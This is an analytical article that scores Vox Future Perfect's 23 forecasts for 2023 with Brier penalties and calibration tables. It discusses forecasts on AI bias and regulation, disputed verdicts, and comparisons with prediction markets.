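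There was still a case for asking the question. A forecast can put on record that an industry is expected to sell products with known faults, which is not acceptable just because everyone expects it. If the forecast had been wrong, readers would also have learned that companies had fixed the problem, delayed their launches or stopped admitting to bias.

A numerical question would have been more useful. Luccioni and colleagues released their code, so a forecaster could have asked what share of women the next OpenAI model would show across the same 146 professions. Anyone who extrapolated from DALL-E 2 would have predicted too low a share and had to explain the mistake a year later.

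### What governments did in 2023

Samuel's other reason was the lack of regulation. Governments paid much more attention to AI after GPT-4's release that spring, but very little of what they agreed to had legal force by the end of the year.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Whom it bound that year |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July | Nobody in law |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | In force 15 August | Companies offering such services to the public in China |
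| US executive order on AI | 30 October | Federal agencies |
| AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | 1–2 November | Nobody |
| Political deal on the EU's AI Act | 8 December | Nobody |

The White House commitments came closest to the subject of the forecast. Seven companies, including OpenAI, signed first, and eight more followed in September. They promised to report publicly on the limits of their new models, including effects on fairness and bias. For image generators, this applied to models more powerful than DALL-E 2. OpenAI published the DALL-E 3 system card about ten weeks after signing, but it had published a similar document for DALL-E 2 and would probably have done the same without the promise. The companies agreed to disclose bias but could still release biased models, which made Samuel's forecast more likely to come true.

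President Biden's executive order went further and used the Defense Production Act to require reports from the developers of the largest models. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose this requirement, so it did not apply to companies until 2024. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI that placed no obligations on developers. The EU's negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, but the law did not enter into force until August 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2025.

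China was the exception, with rules that required providers to take steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits when choosing training data and designing models. Samuel's premise was therefore right for the United States and Europe but wrong for China from mid-August. This didn't change the result, since one American company was enough to settle the forecast.

Future Perfect's list had no forecast about any of these events. Some would have been very hard to foresee in January, when few people expected a world summit on AI safety within the year. But the list could have included a forecast on whether negotiators would finish the AI Act in 2023, since the European Commission had proposed it in 2021 and the member states had settled their joint position in December 2022. The outcome was uncertain until the last weeks of the year, and it mattered to companies that wanted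 to sell AI in Europe.

### The 2026 forecast on a federal AI law

In Vox's list for 2026, Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that Congress would not pass, and President Trump would not sign, any comprehensive law focused mainly on AI safety. In a December 2025 executive order, the White House had attacked state AI laws and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Samuel thought such a standard was unlikely to include safety duties. There was no agreement on its form, the attempt to block state laws was unpopular even among Republicans, and technology companies were lobbying for looser rules.

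She allowed for narrower measures, such as AI provisions in a defence bill, and suggested that a comprehensive law would require companies to carry out safety plans. If Congress passed such a law and Trump vetoed it, her forecast as literally worded would fail because Congress would have acted, even though there would still be no law.

On 5 December 2026 the forecast looked almost certain to come true. If the chance of a law had been 10 percent for the whole year and the same every day, less than 1 percent would remain for the last 26 days. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed federal legislation that included mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block dangerous training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress the same month, and the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means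 for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But the new Congress does not meet until January 2027, after the forecast's deadline, and Trump could veto what it passes.

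## How the 23 forecasts were scored

Vox published its verdicts in the last days of 2023, in *The 14 predictions that came true in 2023 — and the 7 that didn't*. The table lists all 23 forecasts from most to least confident. The last column gives each forecast's Brier penalty, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome.

| Forecast | Probability | Verdict | What happened | Penalty |
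|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Supreme Court vacancy | 90% | Right | All nine justices stayed | 0.01 |
| China will not invade Taiwan | 90% | Right | No invasion | 0.01 |
| A new country joins NATO | 90% | Right | Finland joined in April | 0.01 |
| No US approval of a nasal Covid vaccine | 90% | Right | No approval | 0.01 |
| A company knowingly releases a biased image or video model | 90% | Right | DALL-E 3 | 0.01 |
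| US misses its refugee target | 80% | Right | About 60,000 admissions, target 125,000 | 0.04 |
| Putin still president | 80% | Right | Still president | 0.04 |
| Finland happiest country, US outside top 12 | 75% | Right | Finland 1st, US 15th | 0.06 |
| *Top Gun: Maverick* does not win Best Picture | 75% | Right | *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won | 0.06 |
| Biden is Democratic frontrunner | 70% | Right | Clear favourite | 0.09 |
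| Supreme Court rules affirmative action unconstitutional | 70% | Wrong | Ruling left out military academies | 0.49 |
| US recession | 70% | Wrong | The economy grew | 0.49 |
| Starship reaches orbit | 70% | Wrong | Two launches, neither reached orbit | 0.49 |
| Supreme Court sides with the pork industry | 70% | Wrong | California's law survived | 0.49 |
| Farm antibiotic sales rose in 2022 | 65% | Right | Up about 4 percent | 0.12 |
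| Trump is Republican frontrunner | 60% | Right | Clear favourite | 0.16 |
| US inflation above 3 percent | 60% | Right | 3.4 percent by the consumer price index | 0.16 |
| US approves a psychedelic treatment | 60% | Wrong | No approval | 0.36 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 60% | Right | Released 14 March | 0.16 |
| Three lab-grown meat companies start US sales | 50% | Wrong | Two did | 0.25 |
| Over 50 million birds culled for bird flu | 40% | Void | Far fewer during 2023 | – |
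| Beyond Meat's share price breaks $30 | 30% | Void | About $9 at year's end | – |
| Eagles win the Super Bowl | 25% | Wrong | Lost to Kansas City | 0.06 |

### The score with the probabilities put back

Vox's tally of 14 right and 7 wrong leaves out the probability given to each forecast. If the staff had put 99 percent on all 21 graded events, the tally would have been the same, but the Brier score would have been 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time.

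The penalties for the probabilities the staff actually gave add up to 3.58, and the Brier score is 0.17. Giving every event a two-in-three chance would have scored 0.22. That baseline has an advantage because two in three is the share of the events that happened, which nobody could have known in January. The staff beat it because they gave higher probabilities to the events that happened, averaging 77 percent, than to the ones that didn't, averaging 59 percent.

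The forecasts were not much overconfident overall, either. The 21 probabilities add up to 14.9 expected events, and 14 happened. If every probability had been exactly right, the expected Brier score would have been 0.18, and chance would typically have moved it by about 0.04 in either direction.

| Probability | Forecasts | Expected to happen | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
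| 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 65% | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The 70 percent forecasts stand out. Only Biden's lead came true, and the four misses account for more than half of the total penalty. If 70 percent had been the correct probability for each and the events were independent, the chance of one success or none would have been

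$$0.3^5 + 5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^4 \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percent. But nobody had a reason to single out the 70 percent group before seeing the results. Three levels had at least four forecasts, and the chance that at least one of them would fall short this badly was about 6 percent. The result also depends on a single disputed verdict. If the affirmative action forecast counts as right, two of the five came true, and the chance of doing that badly or worse rises to 16 percent.

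The differences between the authors' average scores are just as fragile. Samuel's five forecasts average 0.10, Matthews's nine 0.18, Walsh's three 0.21 and Torrella's four graded ones 0.22. Torrella's largest penalty came from the pork case, which the justices decided 5–4. One more vote for the industry would have lowered his average to 0.12. In Vox's list, he had named Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch as possible swing votes, and both voted against the industry.

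The two AI forecasts average 0.085, half the score of the whole list. If their probabilities were correct, there was a 54 percent chance that both would come true, so this result is unsurprising. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until January 2024, the average would have been 0.185, slightly worse than the 0.18 for the other 19 forecasts. Because both events happened, anyone who gave them higher probabilities would have scored better on them, even someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every forecast 95 percent.

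### Affirmative action, Starship and inflation

Matthews marked his affirmative action forecast wrong, although most people would say he had predicted the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. He had forecast in January that the court would strike down affirmative action "across the board" at public or publicly funded institutions, and said that an exception for military academies would make him wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling did not address the academies. Leaving the question open is not quite an exception, but it meant the ruling was not across the board.

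A Manifold market on the simpler question of whether the court would rule against affirmative action in 2023 resolved at 100 percent. A Metaculus question about the same case, *Will the Supreme Court end racial preferences in university admissions* (2022), also resolved yes. Marking Matthews's forecast correct would lower the list's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.15.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that the simpler wording, which asked whether the court would "rule against Affirmative Action", needed much more clarification. It could cover anything from a ban on openly stated preferences, which universities could evade by keeping quiet, to a rule that any evidence of racial preference was grounds for a lawsuit. Matthews's condition resolved only part of this ambiguity, but he had published it six months before the ruling.

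SpaceX launched Starship in April and November and lost the rocket both times. Matthews's mistake was to assume an 80 percent chance of success, which was high for a new vehicle. He compared it with the 99 percent success rate of SpaceX's Falcon rockets, but the company's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights.

Matthews's calculation also left out the chance that a successful flight wouldn't qualify as reaching orbit. SpaceX planned for the ship to come down in the Pacific before completing an orbit, so even a perfect test might not have counted. If he had given even odds that a successful flight would qualify, his 72 percent would have fallen to 36. He later called orbit a badly chosen threshold. *Will SpaceX's first Starship orbital flight test be launched successfully* (2022), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, required only that the first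 stage separate. That happened on the November flight, months after the question's 1 March deadline.

During the year, a trader in Manifold's market *SpaceX's Starship will reach orbit*, which depended on Vox's verdict, asked whether the planned flight path would count as reaching orbit. Another could not imagine the journalists marking the forecast wrong "over a technicality". Neither of Starship's flights that year went well enough to show whether Vox would have been lenient.

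The inflation forecast has had less attention, but it was scored as correct and could arguably have been scored as wrong. Matthews did not say which measure of inflation he would use. When he explained his error about 2022, he cited the Federal Reserve's preferred index, which tracks consumer spending more broadly than the better-known consumer price index. Over the year to December 2023, the consumer price index rose 3.4 percent and the Fed's preferred index rose 2.6 percent. If the forecast were scored on the Fed's preferred index, it would be wrong, the tally would be 13 to 8, and the Brier score would be 0.18.

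### The two void forecasts

Torrella wrote both forecasts that Vox withdrew. The one on bird flu said that over 50 million birds "will be culled due to US bird flu outbreaks" but gave no start date. More than 53 million had already died in the outbreak that began in 2022, so anyone who counted the whole outbreak could have called the forecast true on the day it appeared, although it was false for 2023 alone.

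Good Judgment Open worded the question better in *As of 30 June 2023, how many birds in commercial and backyard* (2023), which specified the period, the kinds of flock and the government table that would supply the number. Vox next gave a 60 percent chance that the toll for calendar year 2024 would pass 20 million, in a forecast reproduced in Manifold's *Vox Future Perfect 2024*. Vox noted that nearly all of the 2023 culling had come in the last couple of months.

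Vox forecast that Beyond Meat's share price would "break $30 at the end of the year". It is unclear whether the price had to be above $30 when the year ended or only had to pass $30 at some point, such as during a brief peak in June. The ambiguity didn't affect the score because the price never came close to $30. For 2024, Vox forecast that the share price of Oatly, another food company, would not exceed $5 during the year, and Manifold's market on that forecast resolved without difficulty.

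Including the two void forecasts barely changes the Brier score. The score is 0.170 over the other 21 forecasts and 0.167 over all 23 if neither event happened. If the bird flu forecast counts as true for the whole outbreak, the score over all 23 is 0.175.

The effect on the tally is larger and depends on how forecasts below 50 percent are scored. Both forecasts had headlines saying that something "will" happen but gave it a probability below 50 percent. The only other forecast like this was Walsh's on the Eagles.

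### The Eagles and the change of rule

Walsh gave the Eagles a 25 percent chance of winning the Super Bowl. They lost, so Vox marked the forecast wrong. But Walsh had rated a loss three times as likely as a win, and the forecast's Brier penalty of 0.06 is the same as that of the *Top Gun* forecast, which Vox marked right.

Vox's 2025 scorecard counts an unlikely event that does not happen as a "correct call", which would reverse this verdict. Torrella's forecast on lab-grown meat, at exactly 50 percent, would become undecided. Applied to 2023, the 2025 rule gives 15 right, 5 wrong and 1 undecided. The two void forecasts would also become correct calls if Vox graded them on what happened during 2023. If Vox had treated them as it treated the Eagles forecast, they would have been two more misses, for a tally of 14 right and 9 wrong.

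Vox's percentages for different years are therefore not comparable. For 2022, Vox counted two partly right forecasts as full successes and reported a batting average of .636. For 2025, it counted ties as half a win and reported .800. The 2023 results come to .667 as Vox graded them and .738 under the 2025 rule.

The new rule handles probabilities below 50 percent more sensibly, but it also makes it easier to get a high score. At least ten of the 19 correct calls for 2025 were for unlikely events that didn't happen, such as Congress abolishing the Department of Education, at 5 percent. If Vox had graded those as it graded the Eagles forecast, all ten would have been wrong. The Brier score avoids this problem because it gives the same penalty to a 25 percent forecast that something will happen and a 75 percent forecast that it won't.

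### How outsiders did on the same questions

The politics site Electoral-Vote rated two of Matthews's forecasts in January 2023, before anyone knew the results. In *Looking Forward*, it gave his Trump forecast 2.5 out of 5 for boldness and called the outcome close to a coin flip. His affirmative action forecast got 0.5, because the site found it "nearly inconceivable" that two conservative justices would side with the liberals. Matthews had also given the affirmative action forecast a higher probability than the Trump one, but it didn't count as correct under the detailed terms he had set.

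Electoral-Vote calculated an average of .317 for pundits' 2022 predictions, half of Vox's figure for that year. This is poor evidence that Vox's staff were better than other pundits, because Electoral-Vote chose which predictions to grade and included Nostradamus in its selection for 2023.

Odds on shared questions allow a closer comparison, although the available ones date from mid-February, when forecasters had six more weeks of news than the journalists. Metaculus forecasters gave Putin a 90 percent chance of staying in power, while Matthews had given him 80. Manifold's traders were also much more confident than Matthews about GPT-4. The journalists' forecasts were more accurate on three other questions. Traders put the chance of a new NATO member at about 85 percent, while Matthews had said 90, and they put the chance of a Supreme Court vacancy above 17 percent, while Torrella had said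 10. The largest difference was over Trump. Traders gave him a 41 percent chance or less of ending the year as the Republican favourite, while Matthews had given him 60.

These five questions show no clear winner, but a larger contest that winter gives some idea of how well the two sites forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reported on about 3,300 people who gave probabilities for fifty events, several of which were also on Vox's list. Manifold's prices would have placed in the 89th percentile and Metaculus's forecasts in the 99.5th. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would have done very slightly better than the average participant.

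So Vox's margin over 50 percent was not trivial, though its writers chose their own questions and could include safe ones, while the contestants had to answer questions someone else had chosen. Without the five forecasts at 90 percent, Vox's Brier score would be 0.22. Its Starship error is more understandable given that the rocket's failure to reach orbit was among the results that surprised contestants most.

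### Journalists as their own judges

Each author had an interest in a favourable verdict, and many of the outside markets could not independently check the scores. The Manifold markets on Vox's Starship and Oatly forecasts, for example, were set to follow Vox's own judgment.

Independent questions are more useful. Metaculus ran *In 2023, will SpaceX's Starship reach orbit?* (2022), *In 2023 will there be any change in the composition* (2022) of the Supreme Court and *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?*, and all three resolved the same way as Vox's forecasts. Vox judged its affirmative action forecast more strictly than the outside sites did. It was also strict about the Eagles and about lab-grown meat, which Torrella had given no more than even odds.

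The two void verdicts are harder to explain as strict scoring. Withdrawing a badly worded forecast is reasonable, but the person who wrote it should not make that decision, since he can use it to remove a miss. If Vox had scored these two forecasts the way it scored the Eagles forecast, it would have had nine misses instead of seven.

Conditions written in January did the most to keep the grading fair. Matthews had set one about the military academies, and he followed it even though it lost him a point that almost any reader would have given him. His inflation forecast left him a choice of index, and it was scored in his favor.
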